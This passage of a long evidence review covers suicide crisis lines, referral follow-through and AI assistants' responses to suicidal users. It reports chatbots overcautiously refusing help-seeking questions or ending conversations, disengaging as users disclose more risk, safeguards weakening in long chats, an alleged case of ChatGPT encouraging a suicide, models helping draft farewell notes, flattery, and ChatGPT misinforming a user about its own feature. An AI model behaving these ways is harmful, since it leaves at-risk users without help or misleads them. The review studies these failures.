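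Mishara's team also compared helpers' behaviour with changes in callers during 1,431 crisis calls. Callers improved more when the helper showed empathy and respect, made good contact and worked on the problem with them. Active listening, which relies heavily on reflections, did not predict improvement. However, the study wasn't randomised, and a friendly caller who is already calming down is easier to treat warmly. The observers also rated both the helper and the caller.

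Gould and colleagues (2013) avoided part of this problem by randomly assigning Lifeline centres to earlier or later dates for Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST), a two-day workshop. Observers rated 1,507 calls. According to Hoffberg and colleagues, callers who spoke to trained counsellors were more likely to become less suicidal (odds ratio 1.74), less overwhelmed (1.46) and more hopeful (1.35) during the call. Trained counsellors were also more likely to explore the caller's ambivalence about dying (1.65) and reasons for living (1.46).

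SPRC's *ASIST's Impact on Crisis Center Counselors*, a summary by an American suicide prevention centre, reports that trained counsellors were no more likely than untrained ones to show empathy, build rapport, or ask about plans or past attempts. The training's benefit probably came from something more specific than warmth. Talking about both sides of a caller's ambivalence is a good candidate, and it is also central to motivational interviewing. Yet training in motivational interviewing brought no improvement at the Dutch chat line that Janssen and colleagues studied, though their comparison was not randomised.

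The trial of ASIST measured callers only until they hung up, but how a caller feels at that point seems to matter later. In *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007), researchers assessed 1,085 suicidal callers and reached 380 of them again within three weeks. How strongly a caller intended to die at the end of the call was the best predictor of whether they were suicidal afterwards.

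Callers' promises at the end of a call are a poorer guide. Mishara and Daigle, in *Effects of Different Telephone Intervention Styles With Suicidal Callers*, listened to 617 calls at two centres. In 68% of the calls, the helper and caller agreed on what the caller would do, and callers kept just over half of those agreements, as far as the researchers could establish. In a later study in Quebec, 42% of callers said a week afterwards that they had done what they agreed to do, and 40% said they had not. The Quebec researchers reached only 8.7% of the original callers, and those who had broken an agreement may have been less willing to talk. An assistant that counts "OK, I'll call tomorrow" as a success would count many calls that never happen.

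### What callers say two weeks later

Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed recent account from callers, in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*. They interviewed 437 suicidal adults, on average 13 days after a call to one of 12 centres. Nearly all (97.7%) said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had done at least a little to stop them from killing themselves. But 40.8% had had suicidal thoughts since the call.

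Callers who rated the counsellor higher on connection, joint problem-solving and attention to safety were more likely to say the call had helped a lot and less likely to have had further suicidal thoughts. A plan for a future crisis also seemed useful, since 76.6% of callers who had one said the call had helped a lot, compared with 59.0% of those without one. Receiving a referral to mental health services made no difference to any of the three outcomes measured.

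Referrals may still be useful, since two weeks is too short for most treatment to work and counsellors may refer the callers who need the most help. The study had no comparison group, and grateful callers tend to praise both the counsellor and the result. It also took place in 2020 and 2021, before 988 began. Still, the results suggest that callers value a good conversation and a plan for next time more than a referral.

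People who write to crisis services give somewhat lower ratings than callers do. Gould and colleagues report that in their earlier surveys, nearly 90% of people who contacted Crisis Text Line, an American text service, found it helpful, as did two thirds of suicidal people who used the Lifeline's chat. In both surveys, nearly half of the suicidal respondents felt less suicidal by the end of the conversation. The gap between phone and chat may come from the survey method, because callers answered a human interviewer while chat and text users filled in an automated form.

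Some research since 988 launched has focused on how much people use it. Purtle, Mauri and colleagues (2025), in *Use of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline*, estimated contacts nationwide through the end of 2024, and *Utilization and Operational Performance of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* (2026) describes the service in Nevada. Higher use is good if the calls help, and a 2026 review, *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, found less suicidal distress after contact in all nine phone-line studies it included.

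It is harder to show that crisis lines save lives. RAND's *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California* says that no study had shown that hotlines reduce a community's suicide rate. However, a 1997 meta-analysis by David Lester found a preventive effect across 14 studies of suicide prevention centres. The disagreement is partly about what counts as proof, because these studies compare places or periods with and without a centre, which can differ in many other ways.

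### Who goes on to use a referral

About half of callers referred to mental health care use a mental health service soon afterwards. Gould, Munfakh and colleagues (2012), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, interviewed 654 callers roughly two weeks after a counsellor had given them a referral. Of the 403 referred to a mental health service, 35.0% had used that service and another 16.6% had found a comparable one.

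The average combines two very different groups. Among callers who were already in treatment when they rang, 76.7% used a mental health service afterwards, compared with only 26.1% of the others. Likewise, two thirds followed up a referral back to a current or former provider, compared with 15.8% for a referral to a new one. Much of the apparent success was therefore people returning to care they already had. For a user who has told nobody but an assistant, 26% is the better guide, but even that is probably too high, because these people had already chosen to ring a crisis line and only about half of those eligible took part in the study. The study was not randomised, so it also can't show how many would have sought care without the referral.

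The interviewers asked 141 callers why they had not used a service. More than half (53.2%) thought the problem was not serious enough or that they could handle it without treatment. Cost came next at 34.0%, followed by personal reasons such as being too busy or losing the number (31.2%), and distrust, stigma or bad experiences (30.5%). Others mentioned waiting lists and transport. Another 43 people did not remember getting a referral. An assistant's referral at least stays on the screen, where a user can find it the next day.

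This study does not show how common fear of hospitalisation is among suicidal callers. Jaroszewski and colleagues cite it for the finding that about 40% had this fear, but its published list of reasons has no such category. The figure closest to 40% is for cost, which 41.2% of suicidal callers named.

The study also does not support the idea of help-negation, since suicidal callers were about as likely to use a service as callers in other kinds of crisis (51.9% and 51.2%). However, the people most prone to help-negation would not have rung a crisis line.

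Veterans who call a crisis line reach care far more often than other callers. Hoffberg and colleagues summarise a study in which researchers matched 13,444 referred callers to the Veterans Crisis Line with their medical records. Within a week, 91% of those who had used veterans' health care before had attended in person, as had 71% of those who had not. The line can pass a referral to a suicide prevention coordinator in the veterans' own health system, so, as with the quitline callbacks in Houston, the next step does not depend entirely on the caller. But the comparison with other callers is not randomised, and the researchers could include only 64% of the eligible referrals. Veterans also have a health system ready to receive them, which many other callers don't.

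### Staying in contact after a refusal

A caller can refuse every referral and still agree to hear from the line again. 988 Lifeline (2023) requires its centres to offer follow-up to everyone who reports suicidal thoughts within the past 24 hours. If the person consents, a counsellor normally rings one to three days later and at least once more after that. If nobody answers, the counsellor tries at least three times, including once on a different day. The counsellor asks how the person is and whether they are in danger, goes over their plan and helps them connect with other services.

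Under these rules, centres could count only telephone follow-up, though those able to send texts could offer them too. Someone who wrote to 988 because they could not face speaking might therefore have to accept a phone call to stay in touch. Requiring a call is odd here, since users of Koko and ResourceBot strongly preferred text lines.

Callers who receive follow-up generally say it helps. *Follow-up with callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline*, by Gould, Lake and colleagues, covers 550 callers at six centres. Of those interviewed, 80% believed that follow-up had stopped them from killing themselves, and 90.6% said it had kept them safe. The study had no comparison group, and people who found the calls annoying could stop taking them. 988 Lifeline's guidance for centres also links follow-up before an appointment to higher attendance, but the two studies it cites tested telephone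 support for patients in ordinary medical care, not crisis line callers.

### Safety plans with follow-up calls

Hospitals provide better evidence, because staff know who the patient is and can check what happens later. In a large study, *Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-up vs Usual Care* (2018), Barbara Stanley, Gregory Brown and colleagues looked at suicidal patients who went home from the emergency departments of nine veterans' hospitals. At five of the hospitals, staff worked with the patient to make a *safety plan*, a short written list of warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and steps to make the surroundings safer. Staff then telephoned at least twice to check on the patient, revise the plan and encourage them to start treatment. The other four hospitals gave their usual care.

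Over the next six months, 3.03% of the 1,186 patients in the first group showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.29% of the 454 in the second. Patients with a plan and calls also had about twice the odds of attending at least one mental health appointment. The researchers did not randomise patients or hospitals, so the five hospitals may have been better in other ways. The study also can't separate the effect of the plan from the effect of the calls.

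A safety plan suits a person who wants to manage alone, because it starts with what they can do themselves before turning to friends and professionals. The person doesn't have to admit to an illness or promise to see anyone. *Implementation of Safety Planning at 988 Crisis Centers in Missouri* (2025) found that a plan may not meet every caller's needs, and that some callers' circumstances make it hard to complete. Hoffberg and colleagues suggest adapting the combination of a safety plan and follow-up calls for crisis lines, but note that callers would have to say who they are. Many people ring a crisis line because they can remain anonymous.

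### Letters to people who had refused treatment

The trial that bears most directly on refusal is Jerome Motto and Alan Bostrom's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention* (2001). Its 843 participants had been in hospital in San Francisco because of depression or suicidal thoughts, and had refused further treatment a month after leaving. Motto and Bostrom randomly assigned about half of them to receive 24 short letters over five years, monthly at first and then less often. Staff wrote that they would be glad to hear from the person and hoped they were well. They did not ask the person to come back, take medicine or do anything else.

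In the first two years, 1.8% of the people who received letters died by suicide, compared with 3.5% of those who did not, a statistically significant difference. These percentages represent about seven and 16 deaths, so a few more or fewer would have changed the conclusion. The difference then shrank gradually and had disappeared by the fourteenth year. Behavioral Health Link's *The Most Underrated Lifesaver in Crisis Care*, a blog post by a vendor to crisis services, describes "a nearly 50% reduction in suicide deaths", which fits only the first two years.

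Later randomised trials used postcards or text messages and had mixed results:

- In Australia, Gregory Carter and colleagues (2005) sent eight postcards over a year to people who had been in hospital after harming themselves. About as many people came back to hospital as in the comparison group (15.1% and 17.3%), but they came back roughly half as many times in total.
- In Iran, Hossein Hassanian-Moghaddam and colleagues (2011) followed 2,300 patients for a year. Among those who received postcards, 3.0% attempted suicide, compared with 5.1% of the others.
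- In New Zealand, Annette Beautrais and colleagues (2010) found no clear effect once they had allowed for how often people had harmed themselves before the trial.
- In the United States, Katherine Comtois and colleagues (2019) sent text messages to soldiers and marines. The messages did not improve either of the trial's main outcomes, though fewer of the people who received them reported a suicide attempt (9% compared with 15%).

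None of these later trials selected people for having refused treatment, so they don't exactly replicate the first. The effect on deaths is unconfirmed, and the evidence on attempts is promising but inconsistent. The idea is still worth taking seriously because it is cheap and puts no pressure on the person. If someone refuses help partly out of reactance, a message with no request in it gives them nothing to resist. But the letters came from a hospital, often from someone the patient had met, and an automatic message from an assistant might not mean the same thing.

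### Brief help and later care

In *Association of Suicide Prevention Interventions With Subsequent Suicide Attempts*, Stephanie Doupnik and colleagues (2020) pooled 14 studies of brief interventions, covering 4,270 patients in emergency departments and similar settings. Staff saw the patient once and offered some mixture of safety planning, help with arranging care, a short course of counselling and later calls or letters. Patients who had this extra help were less likely to attempt suicide afterwards (odds ratio 0.69) and much more likely to reach follow-up care (odds ratio 3.04), but their depression did not clearly improve. If 40% of patients would otherwise have reached follow-up care, the interventions would raise that to about 67%.

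This is among the best evidence that a short encounter can increase linkage. But some of the pooled studies were not randomised, and the interventions differed too much to show which part was responsible. The patients had also come to a hospital or clinic, where staff could book the appointment before the patients left.

### Working through someone else

When a suicidal person refuses all contact, a relative or friend can still ring for advice. *Third-party callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline* (2022) notes a belief that people who do not call for themselves may be at higher risk than those who do. A Canadian trial by Mishara and colleagues tested different support programmes, assigned at random, for the families and friends of suicidal men who would not seek help. The families and friends later reported fewer suicidal thoughts and attempts among the men.

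The reported improvement occurred over time across the programmes, so randomisation does not show that any of them caused it. Many participants also dropped out, and Hoffberg and colleagues found errors in the published results. The trial justifies little more than trying this route again. For an assistant, the equivalent would be to help a worried sister who writes in about her brother, even if he would never write in himself.

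### Sending help without consent

*Active rescue* means sending emergency services to a person at imminent risk, without their consent if necessary. Under the Lifeline policy that Gould and colleagues (2016) describe, a caller is at imminent risk if the counsellor believes the caller will probably kill or seriously harm themselves unless someone acts urgently. The clearest case is a caller who wants to die, intends to act and is able to. The counsellor must first seek the caller's cooperation, and sends help without consent only when nothing less invasive would save the caller's life.

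The policy was partly a response to evidence that centres were doing too little. Mishara's team had listened to 33 calls made during a suicide attempt. The helper was known to have sent emergency services in six, and in eight the caller changed their mind. In the other 19, the observers heard nothing that reduced the danger.

In the 2012 calls, counsellors sent emergency services 94 times with consent and 121 times without it. If no call appears in both counts, 44% of the people sent emergency services had agreed to it. Hoffberg and colleagues wrongly describe the callers who cooperated (76.4%) and those who had emergency services sent without consent (24.6%) as separate groups. The percentages total 101% because some callers agreed to one step but still had the police or an ambulance sent without their consent.

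The 24.6% applies only to calls that the counsellor judged to be an emergency. The 132 counsellors each reported handling about five calls about suicide a week, or some 23,000 in total over the eight months. This suggests that they involved emergency services without the caller's consent in roughly one suicide call in 200. The estimate relies on the counsellors remembering their call numbers accurately and filling in every form, but it is consistent with the figure of less than 1% that Koko gave its users. The data predate 988, so they are only an approximate guide to what a caller can expect now.

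Whether a counsellor uses active rescue without the caller's cooperation depends partly on the counsellor. Volunteers had 2.31 times the odds of doing so, and counsellors who worked longer hours did so less. Callers cannot choose their counsellor, so differences between callers are a less likely explanation, although volunteers may work at times when the calls are harder. More practice seems to help counsellors find a step the caller will accept.

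Researchers have almost never asked people what they thought of being rescued. Gould and colleagues (2025) did not approach callers who needed emergency services, so those callers are not represented in the finding that 97.7% said their call had helped. An earlier evaluation of 1,617 callers in non-suicidal crises included three rescues, and researchers later interviewed two of those people. Some people may be grateful to be alive, while others may decide never to call again, and surveys of callers would then miss them.

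The Lifeline's policy acknowledges that involuntary rescue can traumatise people and deter them from seeking help in future. Some lines reject it altogether. Trans Lifeline, an American phone line run by and for transgender people, promises not to send emergency services without the caller's consent. Its supporters argue that a visit from the police can be dangerous, and people with experience of suicidal crises told Saltz and Leibowicz the same. The line's supporters also argue that callers who fear a police visit will hide how suicidal they are, which leaves the counsellor with less chance to help.

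Defenders of active rescue reply that a person who calls during an attempt is probably ambivalent and may lose consciousness before they can agree to anything. The disagreement depends on how many people rescue saves and how many the fear of it keeps from calling, and nobody knows either number. Lines have different policies, so a user who refuses 988 because of the police might accept a line that never sends them, if the assistant describes both policies correctly.

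## What AI assistants do now: stop, show a number, or stay

A crisis counsellor can keep talking to a caller who turns down every suggestion. Companies that make AI assistants disagree about whether an assistant should do the same. The table sorts current responses by what happens to the conversation. It also lists who has to make the next contact, because smokers in the Houston trials were far more likely to enrol when the quitline rang them.

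| What happens to the conversation | Example | Who makes the next contact |
|---|---|---|
| It stops, and the user sees only a referral | Gemini's policy in early 2026 | The user |
| It continues, with a banner or helpline number | Claude, ChatGPT | The user |
| Someone the user chose in advance gets an alert | ChatGPT's Trusted Contact | The chosen person |
| It continues while a member of staff telephones | Therabot | The member of staff |

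### Stopping the conversation

A *hard stop* ends or suspends the conversation and shows only a referral. When Saltz and Leibowicz compared company policies in February 2026, Google's Gemini was the clearest example. If Google's filters rated a message as probably about suicide or self-harm, Gemini showed crisis resources and did not continue the conversation. Google redesigned Gemini's crisis response in April 2026, so this description may be out of date.

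John Torous, who directs a digital psychiatry division at Harvard, told Hepburn in *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People* that a chatbot's usual answer to a suicidal user amounts to "Don't talk to me, go somewhere else".

Some of these messages offer much more than others. Saltz and Leibowicz reproduce several chatbots' replies to a question about ways to die. One chatbot refused in a single sentence and gave a web address. Another expressed sympathy, then listed three American crisis services and an international directory, and suggested talking to a friend, a therapist or a spiritual leader.

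Cautious filters can also block people who are looking for help. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a 2025 comparison by RAND in which ChatGPT did not directly answer a question about the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, and Gemini did not answer a question about how many people in the United States die by suicide each year. OpenAI and Google have since replaced those models.

### Showing a number and carrying on

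Anthropic's assistant, Claude, uses separate software to detect messages about suicide and self-harm. When the software finds one, a banner with crisis resources appears, and the user can keep talking to Claude. Anthropic limits Claude to adults and runs automated tests to check whether it agrees with a user's hopeless thoughts. ChatGPT responds with sympathy and gives helplines in the conversation. It may also suggest a grounding exercise, in which a distressed person focuses on what they can see, hear and touch.

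A banner keeps the number in view without the assistant having to repeat it in each reply, so the assistant can respond to "I'm not calling that" by asking a question. This might have spared R52, the respondent who gave up and went to bed, some of the irritation. Nobody seems to have tested whether users mind a banner less than a number in the reply.

Other companies are less strict. Meta offers a filter for suicide and self-harm to developers who build products on its Llama models, but lets them decide whether to use it. In February 2026, the terms of use of the Chinese company DeepSeek did not mention self-harm.

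A 2025 California law, SB 243, requires operators of "companion chatbots" to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini can count as companion chatbots, according to *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis for state legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what should happen after an assistant shows a crisis number.

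However, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research from October in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to resources. Critics of automatic referrals and critics of missing ones may both be right, about different products or different kinds of message.

### Alerting someone the user chose

In May 2026, OpenAI added an optional feature called Trusted Contact to ChatGPT. The user names a person in the settings, and ChatGPT alerts that person if it detects a serious safety risk. This avoids two of the obstacles to ringing a helpline, because the user knows the contact and doesn't have to reach out first.

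The feature does nothing for a user who has not set it up, and many people may not know that it exists. Rhitu Chatterjee, reporting for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), tried in September to find out how ChatGPT tells people about it. Chatterjee and several other ChatGPT users had never seen it mentioned. A colleague then opened a new account and saw no mention of it while signing up. When the colleague asked directly, ChatGPT suggested that she was thinking of a different app. It corrected itself only after Chatterjee insisted.

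The test was slightly unfair, because the colleague seems to have used ChatGPT's voice mode, where Trusted Contact was not yet available. OpenAI told NPR that it was working on adding the feature there, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts. The company also reported "good adoption" but gave no figures. The existing users' experience is harder to excuse. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that the best time to offer the feature is before an emergency.

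People who have been through a suicidal crisis seem to want something like it. Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention non-profit, held focus groups with members of its peer support programme. They wanted to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. Whiteside found the steps simple, but thought they might be harder for someone very upset to follow.

The members of those groups had already told other people about their suicidal thoughts. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, expects people who have told nobody to be more reluctant, because many of them believe they are a burden. For them, naming a contact means admitting they might one day need one. Trusted Contact is therefore likely to miss many of the users who most resist human help, unless they set it up during a better period.

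*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law in September that requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Minors in California will therefore not decide for themselves whether their parents are told. The law, which OpenAI supported, also limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires built-in mental health resources. A parent may be the best person to help, but a teenager who knows about the alert may avoid saying anything that would trigger it.

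### A person who calls

Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, comes closest to a warm handoff. When a user appears to be in danger, the chat continues while a member of the team telephones them, so they have company until a human reaches them. The user can still ignore the call, but they don't have to decide to make one.

As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no big AI company that did anything similar for suicidal users. Human reviewers at some companies might look at a conversation that suggested an imminent threat, but the companies did not connect the user directly to a person or send the police. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

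The number of users is part of the difficulty. About 1.35 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent on ChatGPT. If staff spent 15 minutes on the phone with each of them, the calls alone would occupy more than 8,000 people full time. Many of those users would not need or want a call, so fewer staff would be needed. A company would also need users' phone numbers and agreement, which a research team can collect before a study begins.

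### California's bill to require a pause

The Preventing AI User Self Endangerment (PAUSE) Act, or AB 1988, a bill that California Assembly member Gail Pellerin introduced in February 2026, would have required a hard stop. Its rules begin with a "credible crisis expression", a statement that reasonably indicates intent or desire to harm oneself or others. The operator must judge this from context, not from keywords alone. The full text is in *AB 1988* (2026), on the legislation tracker GovBuddy.

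After one such statement, the chatbot must acknowledge the user's distress without judgement, encourage them to seek human support at once and show them how to call, text or chat with 988. It must also warn them that if they make another such statement within 72 hours, a pause will start. If they do, the chatbot must immediately stop replying. The screen then shows a similar message, explaining that the pause is meant to interrupt rumination and make the user's feelings less intense.

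The pause lasts until a human moderator has read the statements in context and decided what to do under the company's published policy. The moderator could restart the chat, suspend or cancel the account, or notify contacts or the authorities, and must record the reason. The company must not call the pause a punishment, or give the user a diagnosis or a risk level while it lasts.

An earlier version of the bill set the pause at 20 minutes. The amended version sets no time limit on the pause and no deadline for the review, so someone writing at one in the morning might have to wait until a moderator is free. It also does not require the moderator to have clinical training or to speak to the user.

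The Assembly passed the bill with little opposition. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1988* (2026) records votes of 14–0 and 16–0 in two earlier committees. In *Bill Analysis* (2026), staff of the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences recommended supporting it. The only opponent that the privacy committee listed, a broadband and video trade association, objected to the definition of a companion chatbot, not to the pause. In the Senate, however, Pellerin had three committee hearings cancelled in June, the last on the 26th. The legislature's two-year session ended in August, so the bill has probably lapsed, though a legislator could introduce it again.

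Supporters of the bill rely on evidence about human help. The bill's text refers to crisis counselling research in which pauses and interruptions reduced impulsivity, and its sponsor, Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, wrote that timely human intervention can reduce the risk within minutes. But a pause gives the user only time and a phone number, not a human. Some impulses may well pass in that time, but the evidence on helpline boxes and on ResourceBot gives little reason to expect that a user who has already refused the number will ring it because the chat has paused.

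The two-statement rule could also discourage honesty. Counsellors ask directly whether a person is thinking of suicide, and a good assistant would too. Suppose the man who wrote to the assistant at one in the morning has already received the warning. If the assistant then asks whether he intends to kill himself tonight, he will know from the warning that a truthful "yes" would end the conversation. The threshold is also low, since it includes the desire to harm oneself without any intent. The standards for 988's predecessor treated desire alone as fairly common and not as imminent danger.

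### The case for staying

*From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* argues the opposite, that companies have designed some chatbots to protect themselves from lawsuits. These chatbots readily tell a user how to feel less sad, but refuse to help someone at high risk or give them a standard helpline message. A teenager opening up for the first time might take that message as a rejection and not try again. The article adds that for some users, the chatbot is the only listener available at that moment.

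The article's model for a better assistant is the community helper. Since at least the 1970s, suicide prevention programmes have trained teachers, religious leaders and other people without clinical qualifications to notice a crisis, listen, and connect the person with help. An assistant in this role would ask directly about the danger, keep talking before and during the referral, and look for a next step the user finds feasible. It might help the user rehearse a call to a crisis line or find a local support group. It would also state plainly that trained humans are more reliable, and recommend emergency care when necessary, even if the user objected.

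The article is a commentary and reports no new data. Its claim about motives is hard to test, since a company that cared only about its users might still choose a helpline message. But the legal incentives are real. The lawsuits in the Assembly committee's analysis mostly concern chatbots that kept talking, and someone who closes the chat after a curt referral leaves no shocking transcript. The article therefore proposes legal protection for companies that follow agreed guidelines for crisis support. Several authors worked for Microsoft, which makes an AI assistant and could benefit from such protection. Two others worked for LivingWorks, a company that trains people in suicide prevention.

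The most detailed evidence that a model can disengage from a suicidal user comes from *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025). The study tested OLMo-2-32b, whose code and training data are public. Forty-three American clinicians and trainees played five fictional clients. Each client disclosed seven risk factors, such as hopelessness, a past suicide attempt or a psychiatric hospital stay, in separate messages. The order varied by client, and the clinicians worded each disclosure themselves. They then marked whether each of the model's 829 replies named the risk, showed empathy, encouraged the client to seek support, gave a specific resource and invited the client to say more.

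The model nearly always showed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support. It gave a specific resource in 41% of replies but invited the client to say more in only 14%. These invitations became rarer as the client made more disclosures. For a message about past self-harm, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% at the start of a conversation to 0.8% by the seventh message. Over the same period, the model became more likely to acknowledge the danger, so it apparently still detected the risk even as it did less to keep the person talking.

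The experiment cannot separate the effect of risk from the effect of length, because every message added both a disclosure and another turn to the conversation. Comparison conversations about gardening could have shown whether the model also asks fewer questions when nobody is in danger. The experiment tested only OLMo-2-32b, an older model comparable to GPT-4o mini. A reply without an invitation is also much milder than a hard stop, because the user can write again. No real users took part, so the study can't show whether anyone would have left.

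Other research suggests that other models have the same problem. Saltz and Leibowicz cite Santos and colleagues (2025), who tested six leading models on the same five criteria and found that few consistently kept the conversation open. Several of Judd's colleagues work at Sentio University, whose summary *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* describes withdrawal as a failure much harder to see than the harms that make headlines.

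### The case for stopping

Continuing a conversation can harm the user. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that their safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer. One family's lawsuit, listed in the Assembly committee's analysis, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a 23-year-old Texan during a four-hour conversation before he died by suicide in July 2025. If this is true, almost any interruption would have been better than what the chatbot wrote.

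Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes tests of six major models by the company Mpathic in May. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers to questions about suicide, but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* covers an August study in *Nature Medicine* that used 810 simulated conversations with nine chatbots. The study found that chatbots can reinforce harmful patterns of thought in users with certain vulnerabilities.

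The largest evaluation so far is by Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI systems behave. In August 2026, it published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model versions released between May 2024 and July 2026. Language models played users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and Transluce measured 14 kinds of behaviour in the replies. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about how real people talk to their assistants, which helped make the simulated users more realistic. Both companies and Google DeepMind also let Transluce study how their consumer apps differ from the versions that outside researchers usually test.

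Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still had trouble with less direct cases, such as fiction or role-play about suicide. The news site Axios adds in *Study* (2026) that most models were too ready to help write farewell notes, even for users who showed clear signs of distress. Sarah Schwettmann, chief scientist at Transluce, said models often miss such signs and carry on with the user's request.

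These results weaken the argument for a hard stop. The easiest trigger for a stop is a plain statement such as "I want to kill myself", which is also where current models do best. The failures are concentrated in conversations where the distress is indirect, and a detector that misses the distress won't stop the conversation either. A hard stop would help most when the user is plainly in danger but the model's replies have gradually come to agree with the user's reasons for dying. Companies could target that situation by checking the model's messages as well as the user's.

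An assistant can avoid doing harm without ending the conversation. For example, it can decline to write a farewell note and still ask who the note is for. The answer may identify someone the user could talk to.

Another argument for stopping is that users can become dependent on the AI. The committee's analysis cites a March 2026 study in *Science* that found AI models endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. After a single conversation with a flattering model, participants were less willing to repair a conflict with another person, yet users tended to trust such models more. This matters for referral because many people turn to an AI after falling out with someone they would otherwise have confided in. But these findings are a reason to avoid flattery at all times, and a pause that begins only in a crisis would come late. Limits on everyday use, like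 those in California's new law for minors, address dependence more directly.

The last argument is that a comforting conversation delays real care. Common Sense Media, an American children's safety non-profit, worked with Stanford psychiatrists to test four leading chatbots in 2025. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, it warned that a chatbot's sympathetic tone can feel helpful while delaying human intervention. This may have happened to Sophie Rottenberg, whose case NPR described, but nobody can know whether she would have told her therapist about her suicidal thoughts if ChatGPT had refused to discuss them.

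Stopping shortens the delay if the user then rings a friend, but not if they go to bed or open a different chatbot, in which case they may also be warier of disclosing anything next time. No study here compares what real users did after a hard stop with what they did after a conversation that continued. Until someone makes that comparison, the better default for a user who says plainly that they are suicidal is to show the number and keep talking, since current models handle such conversations fairly well and a stop offers nothing that a banner doesn't. The case for stopping is much stronger once the model has begun to make things worse.

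### An unsolved handoff

More than 50 people discussed these questions at a Partnership on AI workshop at OpenAI's New York offices on 5 and 6 March 2026. They included staff from AI companies, clinicians, researchers and people who had been suicidal. Saltz and Leibowicz, who prepared the workshop's primer, report that participants called the warm handoff a core design problem that "remains largely unsolved" and thought shared standards could bring quick progress on it.

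Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, which draws on the workshop, groups the responses companies are trying into six common types. It notes that a handoff is especially difficult when users would rather talk to AI than to a human. It also warns that legal requirements in different places may contradict each other or lack evidence, and a compulsory pause would fit that description.

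Participants broadly agreed that it is not enough for each company to measure its own product against its own criteria. Some proposed that a neutral organisation hold sensitive conversation data, so that researchers could study it without relying on any one company. They also wanted agreed practices for what a chatbot should do before, during and after a crisis.

The Partnership on AI has promised guidance on how general-purpose chatbots should respond to people in a mental health crisis. According to its page *AI & Human Connection*, it will release versions from late 2026, invite public comment and finish in 2027. At the start of December 2026, the page still described the guidance as forthcoming.

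## How far an assistant may press a person who keeps refusing

If an assistant keeps talking with a user who has refused human help, it has to decide whether to *press*, which here means raising the subject again and giving reasons. People who work in suicide prevention do this routinely. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a common training called "Question, Persuade, Refer."

### The argument for pressing

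The argument has four premises:

1. The person is in danger.
2. Human help would reduce the danger.
3. Pressing makes it more likely that the person will get this help.
4. The expected gain outweighs the intrusion.

The first premise is weak because nobody can predict suicide well. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies of software that predicts these outcomes, mostly from health records. Only 6% to 17% of the people the software flagged went on to die by suicide or need hospital treatment for self-harm. Older methods are no better. *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization* (van Gelderen, Marquard and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2011 analysis in which 97% of patients rated high risk did not die by suicide, while 60% of those who did die would have been rated low risk.

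Poor prediction is a strong objection to forcing help on someone but a weak objection to mentioning help again. Suppose an assistant flags 100 users, ten of whom would otherwise harm themselves. Sending the police to all of them would needlessly put 90 people through a frightening visit, while asking all of them a direct question would burden them very little. A man who says he will kill himself tonight has also revealed something that his health records probably don't contain.

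Some new evidence suggests that human help reduces the danger. Shastri (2026), in *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch*, reports a study that compared suicides among Americans aged 15 to 23 with a projection from earlier years. In the two and a half years after the 988 hotline began, there were nearly 4,400 fewer suicides than projected, or 11% fewer. The gap was larger in the ten states where calls rose most. The study can't prove that 988 caused the difference, and American suicide rates were falling anyway.

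Some services have already harmed the person who is refusing them, and the most drastic kind of help can do more harm than good. *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), a post on the New York Federal Reserve's blog Liberty Street Economics, describes a study of involuntary hospitalisation in the county that includes Pittsburgh. Whichever doctor was free decided whether to hospitalise each patient. Some doctors did so in 64% of cases and others in 93%, so the researchers could compare similar patients whose hospitalisation depended largely on which doctor they saw. About 43% of patients were borderline cases, whom some doctors would hospitalise and others would not. For them, hospitalisation raised the risk of death by suicide or overdose within three months by 1.0 percentage point, from a baseline of 1.1%.

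Hospitalised patients also earned less afterwards, were more likely to need a homeless shelter for the first time, and were no more likely to get outpatient care. The study covers one county and does not estimate the effect on patients whom every doctor would have admitted. A study of American veterans that van Gelderen and colleagues describe also found mixed results. Admission was associated with a lower risk of later suicide attempts among people who had attempted suicide within the past day, but generally not among those with suicidal thoughts alone.

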